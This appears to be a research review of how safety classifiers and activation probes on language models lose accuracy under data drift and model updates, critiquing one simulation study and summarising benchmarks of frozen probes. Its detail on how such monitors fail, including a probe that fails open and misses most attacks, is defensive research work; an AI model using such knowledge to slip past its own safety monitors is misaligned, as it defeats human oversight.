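# Classifiers that stay accurate under drift: what domain adaptation, meta-learning and representation regularisation have been shown to do

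## What kinds of drift does a classifier meet?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmful and harmless requests. Developers train it on labelled examples, test it on examples they held back, and then deploy it. After that, its accuracy can fall even if nobody changes it, because users change how they write, a platform rewrites its rules, or an engineer replaces software whose output the classifier uses. Researchers call these changes drift, or distribution shift.

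Replaced software matters most for classifiers that have two parts, as a growing number of safety classifiers for language models do. A large model f turns a text x into a vector z, a list of perhaps a thousand to several thousand numbers. A much smaller classifier g, the head, turns z into a verdict, so the whole classifier is g(f(x)). Researchers call z a representation or an embedding, or an activation when it comes from inside a language model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adds a version number to f, since the model may change from one month to the next while g stays the same.

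The head is often linear. It multiplies each number in z by a weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses a function σ to map the total to a score between 0 and 1: score = σ(w·z + b). A small classifier of this kind, trained on a language model's activations, is called a probe.

This design is used mostly to save computation. A separate guard model has to process every conversation a second time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes such guards for Anthropic's Claude models, reports that they add 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. A probe needs no second pass, because the guarded model has already computed f(x) to answer the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the difference for an open model, Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe on all its layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations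 per token (a word or piece of a word), while a pass through a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion. Using less computation need not reduce accuracy much. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors on their task, with computation reduced by six orders of magnitude.

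Companies have begun to use probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their work informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first stage of a two-stage guard and ran it in shadow mode on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

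### Scores, thresholds and rankings

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold T and flags every text whose score is at least T. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

Operators of safety classifiers set T very high because nearly all traffic is benign. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts produce ten thousand false alarms. When comparing classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

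The commonest summary of a classifier's quality has no threshold in it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A coin-tosser gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose a probe scores five benign and four harmful prompts, the operator has set T at 0.60, and some change then adds 0.15 to every score:

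| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign scores | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.65, 0.80 |
| Harmful scores | 0.55, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| False-positive rate at 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| True-positive rate at 0.60 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| AUROC | 19 of 20 pairs (0.95) | 19 of 20 pairs (0.95) |
| Mean score, against the true share of harmful prompts | 0.51 against 0.44 | 0.66 against 0.44 |

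Adding a constant to every score can double the false alarms at a fixed threshold without changing AUROC, because it doesn't change the ranking. Shire and Kim (2026) base their case on this point in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, arguing that an operator cannot use AUROC to check whether a frozen threshold still performs as it did. AUROC also averages over false-positive rates that no operator would tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore measure the area only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

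The last row of the table concerns calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Nine prompts are too few to bin, but the drift of the mean score away from the true share of harmful prompts gives a rough indication of miscalibration. A classifier can score every harmful text above every harmless one and still be badly calibrated.

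### When the inputs or the labels change

We hold f fixed for now. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each text x appears with each label y in the source data, on which the makers trained the classifier. The distribution q(x, y) describes the same for the target data, on which the operator uses it. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). Researchers name each shift after the factor that changes, as a table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows.

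Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. The classifier meets different texts, but anyone applying the rules would label each of them as before. This is common in content moderation. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, list coded language, new targets of abuse and deliberate evasion among the causes of a toxicity classifier's decline. A change in length alone can also make a classifier less accurate. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe, which averages over all the tokens in a prompt, on short prompts. It missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and, with the threshold unchanged, 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts full of code. The long prompts also carried a different set of harmful requests, but length is surely the main difference. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that the dangerous passage is a tiny part of a long text, so averaging dilutes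 its effect on the score.

Label shift is the case where p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not: harmful texts become rarer or commoner, but look the same as ever. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on some 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and assume that harmful prompts make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Take a classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On evenly split data, 99% of what it flags is harmful. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the figure drops to about 8%. Both rates are the same as before, and so is AUROC, because all of them look at one class at a time or compare the two. Calibration suffers, and so does the patience of whoever reviews the flags. (The real case is messier, since synthetic training prompts also differ in wording from what users type.)

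Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same text gets a different label. For example, Meta rewrote the hate-speech section of its rules on 7 January 2025. The new wording expressly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*), so users may now call gay people mentally ill on Facebook, Threads and Instagram (Fortune, 2025). A classifier trained on labels from the earlier rules would still flag such posts, wrongly under the new rules.

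*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists concept shift as the only type of shift that can leave p(x) unchanged, so it may be undetectable from the posts alone. The paper calls it the hardest type for any learning system because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. In the extreme case, if every label were swapped, the best classifier would become the worst even though no text had changed.

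The types of drift are harder to tell apart in practice than in the algebra. If users invent a new spelling for an old slur, the text is new, so the shift is covariate. If they give a hateful sense to an innocent word already in use, old text gets a new label, which is concept shift. Moderators would call both coded language. The definitions also overlap, because label shift changes p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed, and by Bayes' rule the posterior p(y|x) must then change too.

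### When the model underneath changes

Drift can also occur when the texts and labels stay fixed but f is replaced. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) formalises this case. A probe h is trained on the activations of a model M. An update then turns M into M′, which has the same architecture and tokeniser, so layer 12 of one still corresponds to layer 12 of the other. Duan asks whether h, kept frozen, remains accurate on the activations of M′. This is called representation change. p(x) and p(y|x) stay the same, but g receives a different vector for the same text, so both the distribution of vectors and the label that goes with a given vector may have changed.

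A probe can fail after a model update even if the model still separates harmful texts from benign ones. In a two-dimensional example, harmful texts land at (1, 0) and benign ones at (−1, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 0) scores them +1 and −1. A new version of the model then rotates the space by 90 degrees, which moves harmful texts to (0, 1) and benign ones to (0, −1). The old probe now scores both at zero, although a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that the updated model may still encode the distinction, but the old probe may no longer detect it. Researchers call a probe that has lost accuracy this way stale.

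The problem predates language-model probes. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes companies in which one team trains an embedding model, say to recommend products, and many other teams use its vectors for other purposes, such as detecting fraud. When the first team retrains its model, the other teams' classifiers give arbitrary predictions on the new vectors. In this setting, the new model may also have a different architecture and produce vectors of a different length, which the old classifiers cannot take as input.

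A customer of a commercial service can face a similar problem without working with vectors directly. OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service for screening text, returns a flag and a set of category scores. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* dates the release of a successor to the underlying model, based on GPT-4o, to September 2024. Customers who had set their own cut-off on the old model's scores had reason to recheck it when they switched.

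Updates to language models come in several sorts, and they differ a good deal in how much they disturb:

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and so changes its weights.
- A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, which is the rank Duan used, the correction has 131,072 numbers to learn in place of 16.8 million. Engineers can keep the adapter separate or add it into W for good, which they call merging.
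- Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, say 8 or 4 where the original had 16, to save memory and time. It rounds the weights and teaches the model nothing new. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

Developers also publish new versions of a model, which have had more training of every kind. Almost all measurements of how much each of these changes degrades a frozen probe date from 2026.

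### What the operator has to work with

The possible repairs depend on what data the operator has after the change. In the standard set-up for input shift, the source data have labels and the target data have none. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes this set-up for its own method. Human reviewers may later supply a few labels. When the representation changes, the operator has much more data to work with.

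| Kind of drift | The old labels | New unlabelled data | The same text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Still right, but on the wrong mix of texts | Yes, and they show the new mix | None |
| Label shift | Still right, in the wrong proportions | Yes, and the scores hint at the new proportions | None |
| Concept shift | Wrong wherever the rule has changed | Yes, but they need not reveal the new rule | The text is the same, so it tells nothing |
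| Representation change | Still right | Yes | As many pairs as the operator cares to compute |

The bottom right-hand cell is the important one. After a model update, the operator can run one text through both versions and get a pair, f(x) and f′(x), without an annotator. Hu and colleagues use such pairs to learn a map from new vectors back to old ones. Covariate shift provides no such pairs, because nobody can say which post from this year corresponds to a given post from two years ago. A model update also leaves the labels of existing texts unchanged, so an operator who kept the labelled training texts can run them through the new model and have a labelled training set for it the same day.

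Under Shire and Kim's stricter assumptions, a real operator has only the new weights, unlabelled traffic, and the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold T, with their old scores. The operator gets no new labels and no warning of when an update will come or what went into it. The operator can still estimate the false-positive rate directly by rescoring the stored benign prompts and counting how many now reach T. Estimating the true-positive rate requires harmful prompts labelled earlier.

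Pairing old and new vectors for the same text requires either the old model's weights or stored old vectors. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and a company that deletes user texts for privacy may have the old vectors but no texts from which to compute new ones. It is also not established that anyone leaves a probe frozen while the model beneath it changes; Shire and Kim state that their study assumes this.

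Sahoo and colleagues simulated such changes and recommend three families of methods for building classifiers that withstand them. Domain adaptation adjusts a classifier to the target domain using data from that domain, usually unlabelled. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks or domains so that it adapts quickly or well to a new one. Representation regularisation adds a training constraint that keeps representations stable or makes them similar across domains or versions. If the constraint applies to f itself, only the people who train f can impose it, and they are often not the people who run g.

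## Does a one-degree change in embeddings destroy a safety classifier?

Sahoo and colleagues base their recommendation on an experiment they published in March 2026. In its main result, rotating each embedding by what they describe as about one degree cut the AUROC of a toxicity classifier from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. The classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so an operator who checked only low-confidence scores would have missed most of them. If one degree were enough to do this, hardly any frozen classifier would keep working after an update to the model that produces its embeddings.

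The experiment changed the embeddings artificially, though, rather than by updating a model, and the size of the change differs from what the headline suggests.

### The experiment

The experiment used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from news sites that people have rated for toxicity. Of these, 7,000 were for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Two Qwen models turned the comments into vectors: a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning (training to follow requests). Each comment's embedding was the vector at its last token, scaled to length 1.

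The classifier was logistic regression, the linear head described earlier, applied to standardised features. Each feature was standardised by subtracting its mean over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardisation and the weights were then frozen.

To imitate a series of updates, they altered the test embeddings in three ways, each with a strength δ:

- Gaussian drift adds a separate random number, with standard deviation δ, to every entry of every vector. It stands for training noise or quantisation error.
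- Directional drift adds the same vector, δv, to every embedding. The direction v has length 1, and the authors drew it at random once. It stands for fine-tuning.
- Rotational drift multiplies every embedding by cos(θ)I + sin(θ)Q, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix and θ is δ times 90 degrees. It stands for a change of architecture.

After each alteration, they scaled the vector back to length 1. They raised the strength in equal steps from zero to a maximum of 0.10 or 0.15.

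Without drift, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At a drift strength of 0.02, it fell to about 0.50, while mean confidence dropped by only 14%. Of the classifier's errors, 72% were confident, meaning that it gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.8. Random guessing would misjudge about half of the 2,000 test comments, and at that error rate the classifier would make about 720 confident mistakes.

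Sahoo and colleagues did not test any of the three families of methods they recommend. They also did not try setting a new threshold or retraining the classifier on the drifted vectors, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer the recommended methods to these simpler ones.

They acknowledge some of this. Their first open question is how large drift is in real production updates. They also ask whether the failure is specific to logistic regression, whether it extends to fields such as medicine or code, and whether simply monitoring the length of the embeddings would detect it. The abstract is less cautious, describing the findings as exposing a fundamental fragility in production safety systems.

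### How far does the noise move an embedding?

Unless a source is named, the checks below are new, unpublished calculations from the formulas in the paper's appendix. Nobody has tested them against the original code.

The paper reports that the smaller model's embeddings have 896 dimensions. Gaussian drift with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes each entry only slightly, but the squares of those changes add up across all 896 entries, so the whole perturbation has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. The embedding itself has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. The tangent of the angle between the old and new vectors is therefore about 0.60, which makes the angle about 31 degrees.

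One degree is what you get if the *total* length of the perturbation is 0.02. That is true of directional drift, where the authors multiply a vector of length 1 by δ. The same δ means very different things in the three simulations:

| Kind of drift | Length of the change at δ = 0.02 | Angle at δ = 0.02 | Angle at δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.60 | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | 0.02 | 1.1° | 8.5° |
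| Rotational | 0.03 | 1.8° | 13.5° |

At the top of the range, Gaussian drift rotates an embedding by 77 degrees. Two unrelated random vectors would be about 90 degrees apart, so at that level most of the classifier's input is noise.

The stated widths, 896 and 1,024, still need to be checked against the two models' configuration files. An error in them is unlikely to make the one-degree figure correct, because the total noise grows with the width of the embedding. The angle is 33 degrees at 1,024 dimensions and would be 45 degrees at 2,560.

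The paper also describes a sharp boundary at a drift of 1–2%. With the schedules in its appendix, the first non-zero strength is between 0.014 and 0.03, depending on the number of steps and the maximum. At most one non-zero measurement is therefore below 0.02, which is too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one.

### Why directional drift should leave AUROC alone

Directional drift is about one degree, so it is the type that could support the claim that a one-degree change destroys a safety classifier. However, AUROC should stay the same under this kind of drift.

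Write w_j for the classifier's weight on standardised feature j and s_j for the standard deviation by which that feature was divided. If every embedding gains the vector δv, the weighted sum behind every score changes by

δ × (w₁v₁/s₁ + w₂v₂/s₂ + … ),

and nothing in that expression depends on the text. As in the earlier worked example, a shift common to all texts leaves AUROC unchanged. Standardising the features makes no difference, since it is itself only a shift and a rescaling of each feature.

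Scaling the vectors back to length 1 makes this slightly inexact, because the scaling factor differs from text to text. But at δ = 0.02, a shift in a random direction changes the length of nearly every embedding by less than 0.2%, which is far too little to reorder a ranking substantially.

Others have confirmed the principle on artificial and real data. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) constructed scores for 1,200 cases and shifted them all by the same amount. Accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, but AUROC was unchanged to four decimal places. Shire and Kim shifted real activations along the probe's own direction, the most damaging one available, and AUROC again did not change.

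Sahoo and colleagues used a random direction, which in hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights. Shire and Kim put the average absolute cosine between the two at about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions, and their formula gives 0.027 in 896. So even the shift common to all the scores should be small, typically about a thirtieth of the spread that Gaussian drift produces at the same δ, and the false-positive rate should change modestly at most.

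Yet the paper reports a collapse under directional drift too. Its formulas cannot produce that result, so either the code did not match the appendix or the evaluation contains an error. We cannot tell which from the formulas alone.

### Is 31 degrees of noise enough?

Gaussian drift is different because it adds separate noise to each text, which scrambles their ranking. A change of 31 degrees is also large and could conceivably reduce a classifier to chance. The appendix gives a derivation meant to explain why it did.

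The derivation calculates a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the square of a typical score by the variance of the noise in that score. The authors assume that a typical score is about 1 and that the weight vector has length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The noise variance is then dδ² = 896 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.36, so the ratio is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. They assume that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3.

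Nothing supports that threshold. Noise with a variance of 0.36 has a standard deviation of 0.60, so a text with a typical score of 1 is reclassified only if the noise is below −1, which happens about 5% of the time. These errors make the classifier worse, but it is still far from guessing at random.

If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, a simple formula estimates the effect on AUROC: AUROC = Φ(g/√(a² + b²)), where g is the gap between the two class means, a and b are the standard deviations of the two classes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, gives this formula and finds that it matches the measured AUROC to within 0.004 on average in its main settings.

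If each class has a score variance of 1 and AUROC starts at 0.88, the gap g is 1.66. Adding noise raises both variances from 1 to 1.36, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier that started at 0.85 would end at 0.81. Even at δ = 0.15, where the noise variance is about 20, AUROC would still be 0.60. Under the paper's assumptions, the first step of Gaussian drift therefore lowers AUROC by about four points, compared with the reported loss of 35 or more.

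### Could standardisation have enlarged the noise?

Those assumptions may be wrong, and standardising the embeddings could plausibly have made the real noise much larger. In an embedding of length 1 with 896 entries, a typical entry is about 0.033 in size. If an entry varies by that much from text to text, noise of 0.02 is a bit over half of its normal variation. But language-model embeddings often share a large common component, so an entry may have nearly the same value for every text. If its standard deviation is only 0.002, standardisation divides by 0.002, and the noise of 0.02 becomes ten standard deviations.

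Correlated features can make this worse. If two features rise and fall together, a classifier may give one a weight of +50 and the other −50 to exploit a small difference between them. The large terms cancel in the training data, but the weights multiply independent noise on the two features by about 70.

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, normally limits such pairs, but the paper's account of it is contradictory. The paper prints an objective that averages the loss over the training texts and adds λ times the squared length of the weights, with λ = 1.0, and describes this as the default of scikit-learn, a Python library. Shire and Kim write out the library's actual objective, which sums the loss over the texts and adds half the squared length, with the default constant C = 1. For 7,000 training texts, that corresponds to λ = 0.00007 in the paper's formula, a penalty about 14,000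 times weaker than the printed one.

The authors probably used the library's default penalty, which would have regularised the classifier's weights very weakly. Shire and Kim tuned the penalty on held-out data and, for every model they studied, chose one several hundred times stronger than the default. When they tested the default, their largest loss of AUROC at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. Weak regularisation may well make a classifier more fragile than it needs to be, so part of the reported collapse could be specific to this classifier.

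To bring AUROC from 0.88 down to 0.55, the noise in the scores has to be about nine times as wide as the original spread within a class, and to bring it down to 0.51, 47 times as wide. A strong common component in the embeddings, combined with badly conditioned weights, might produce the first ratio, and perhaps the second.

But noise on that scale should also have made the classifier more confident. It pushes scores far from zero in both directions, and such scores become probabilities close to 0 or 1. For a well-calibrated classifier that starts at an AUROC of 0.88, mean confidence would rise from about 0.80 to 0.96 by the time AUROC had fallen to 0.55, and over 90% of the errors would be confident ones. In the reported results, mean confidence fell and 72% of the errors were confident. The calculated figures assume bell-shaped scores and could be somewhat off, but a different distribution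 is unlikely to turn the predicted rise in confidence into a fall.

Magnified noise would not explain the other simulations either. Directional drift does not change the ranking, whatever the weights are. Rotational drift changes it, but at δ = 0.02 the part of the change that varies from text to text is typically at most a nineteenth as large as under Gaussian drift. If the weights magnified Gaussian noise enough to lower AUROC to 0.55, AUROC on the rotated embeddings would still be about 0.85.

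### Are aligned models harder to guard?

The paper also claims that toxic and harmless comments are 20% less separable in the embeddings of instruction-tuned models than in those of base models. It concludes that aligned systems are, paradoxically, harder to safeguard.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the two models differ in size as well as in training. One is a 0.6-billion-parameter base model and the other a 4-billion-parameter instruct model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a 4-billion-parameter base model, so if the two models came from that series, a comparison at equal size was possible. Any difference found between them might come from instruction tuning, model size or embedding width.

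The Fisher ratio in the appendix depends by construction on the number of embedding dimensions. It divides the squared distance between the class centres, summed over all dimensions, by the *average* variance per dimension. For vectors of length 1, doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubles this ratio even if the classes overlap as much as before. None of the geometric measures is equivalent to the accuracy of a trained classifier, which can ignore the directions in which the classes overlap.

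### What is left of the result

The experiment shows that a fixed linear classifier can fail badly when its input vectors are corrupted. The warning that confidence is a poor way to detect this failure is also sound in principle, because a classifier computes its confidence from the same score that the drift has damaged. But the evidence does not establish that a one-degree change is enough to cause the failure. The one-degree figure comes from a kind of drift that should barely affect AUROC, and the kind that could affect it moves the embeddings by about 31 degrees.

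The three simulations may not resemble real updates. Gaussian drift gives each text an unrelated error of the same average size in every dimension. It is supposed to imitate quantisation, but Varshney notes that quantisation error depends on the input and is concentrated in a few outlier channels. Fine-tuning changes the weights that all texts pass through, so similar texts tend to move in similar ways. When Duan later froze probes and applied real updates, the median loss of AUROC ranged from 0.002 for the mildest form of quantisation to 0.057 for QLoRA.

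The paper's result comes from a single run, with one random seed and one random direction. The run would be easy to repeat, because Civil Comments and the Qwen models are public and logistic regression on 7,000 vectors takes little computing. No replication, correction or public code seems to have appeared, though. Shire and Kim mention the result in one sentence, as a simulation, and do not examine it. Until someone repeats the run, the figure of 0.50 is best left out of estimates of what an update will do to a deployed classifier.

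## What do real model updates do to a frozen classifier?

No 2026 study of real updates reports a general collapse like the one Sahoo and colleagues simulated. Quantisation barely changed how frozen probes ranked texts. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow dataset often lowered the probes' AUROC by five points or more. Replacing the whole model with a new release left the ranking almost intact, but in the worst case it multiplied false alarms at the old threshold by fifteen.

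### Quantisation compared with fine-tuning

Duan published the first large benchmark in June 2026. It covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four kinds of probe, or monitors:

- Harmfulness: harmful against benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts.
- Privacy: text that contains personal data against text that does not.
- Refusal: unsafe prompts against safe ones that merely sound alarming, from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to expose excessive refusal.
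- High stakes: synthetic prompts on the same topics, with either little or much at stake.

Each monitor was a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Each had at most 1,000 examples, with 30% kept for testing. Duan trained five copies of each monitor on different subsamples, froze them, and ran the same test prompts through twelve updated versions of the model. Five updates were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety data and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data.

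A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe copy. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantisation methods. Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell counts only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update, which was true of all 2,520. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more is a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update is an operational failure.

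| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
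| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Wherever Duan set the cut-off for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells had one, compared with more than 35% in every fine-tuned family. Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the adapter was merged, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how engineers serve them.

Duan's confidence intervals for these percentages are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. Of the 2,520 cells, the 1,680 fine-tuned ones come from only eight adapters, four per model, tested at six layers with five overlapping copies of each probe.

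We should also be careful about claiming that QLoRA is especially damaging. The LoRA row averages over three adapters, while the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, and safety training hurt the harmfulness probes most. The two medians differ by 0.020, but the median change varied by up to 0.024 between runs when Duan retrained the safety LoRA adapter with other random seeds.

### Why some monitors suffer more

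The same updates damaged some of the four monitors much more than others. A third of each monitor's cells are quantised and almost never fail, so the overall rates understate how often fine-tuning causes failures. The last column is calculated from Duan's counts and gives ranges where the published totals do not show which monitor a quantised failure belongs to.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
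|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Part of this spread comes from using the same cut-off for all monitors. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the distance between the classes before its AUROC falls by 0.05, compared with 19% for a probe that starts at 0.848. The typical privacy probe lost roughly 31% of this distance and the typical refusal probe 8%, a fourfold difference, whereas their median changes in AUROC differ seventeenfold.

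Duan offers two reasons why privacy probes are fragile. The first is that personal data are a fine-grained feature, close to the surface of the text, and the model may encode them in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. The second is that one adapter directly retrained how the model handles such data. This retraining cannot fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller set of cells the AUROC of privacy probes fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, only one of which was the privacy adapter. Retraining a behaviour also does not necessarily damage a probe for it, since safety training did almost no harm to the refusal probes.

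### Does an update erase the signal?

If a frozen probe fails, training a fresh one on the new activations shows whether the model has lost the distinction or now encodes it in another direction. Duan did this for 42 cells, and the fresh probes recovered a median 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost. So the distinction was still linearly decodable, but in a different direction, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

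Other results agree. Shire and Kim also refitted probes after updates and found a median change in AUROC of 0.002, slightly upwards. For OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) finds that probes for truth make fewer errors after post-training than on the base model, whatever the number of labels. (Post-training is everything that turns a base model, which merely continues text, into one that follows instructions.)

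Retraining a probe may not fully restore its performance at every position. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for the authorship of a text in six model families. At the last position before the answer, probes trained and tested on the same version of a model still worked, but in four of the six families they worked less well after post-training on at least one collection of texts. Some of the signal at that position may have weakened.

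### How a stable ranking hides a broken threshold

Shifting all scores by the same amount does not change AUROC, as the earlier nine-prompt example showed, but it can multiply false alarms at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of them reach it, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. If an update raises every score, benign or harmful, by one benign standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and about 9.2% of benign prompts reach it.

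Shire and Kim tested frozen probes on pairs of public checkpoints, each an older model and its update. They trained the probes to detect harmful prompts on the older model, chose the layer and regularisation strength that worked best there, and set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Then they applied the probes to the newer model without changing the layer or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cells. A probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, meaning that it blocks benign prompts it used to let through. It fails open if the rate falls to half or less.

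Ten of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of them, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes was stale. Six of the cells show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old one | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
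| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference tuning | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the Mistral base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over 1,000 splits of the benign prompts.) The guard also detected twice as many harmful prompts, as it would with a lower threshold. Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the problem in those cells is too many false alarms rather than missed attacks.

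Most of the added false positives are safe prompts that sound dangerous. At layer 16 of the same Mistral pair, the frozen probe flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the update and 48% after it.

Only one cell failed open, which is the more worrying way for a safety classifier to fail. In that cell, Mistral 7B Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, which an operator might welcome, but detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. Lowering every score by one standard deviation would produce nearly this pattern. With the same starting AUROC and bell curves of equal width, that shift would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.04% and detection from about 70% to 31%. One cell is too few to tell how often updates fail this way, and this release was unusual among the updates because it also changed the model's position encoding and attention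 window.

### Eight failures in nine, then three in nine

Shire and Kim ran their study in two phases with quite different results. Eight of nine cells failed in Phase 1, all closed, and three of nine in Phase 2. The phases differ in several ways at once:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Seven pairs, six of them from a base model to its instruct version | Nine pairs, eight of which start from a model that already follows instructions |
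| Input | Raw text | Each instruct model's own chat format |
| Tokens the probe averages over | All | The user's message only |
| Benign prompts that set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Choice of pairs | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any Phase 2 result existed |

Updates to an already instruction-tuned model may well be gentler, but Shire and Kim point out that the chat format or the selection of pairs could also explain the difference. In both Phase 2 cells that failed closed, the input format changed as well as the weights. OLMo 2's step from base model to supervised fine-tuning changed the input from raw text to a chat format, and the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 added a default system message.

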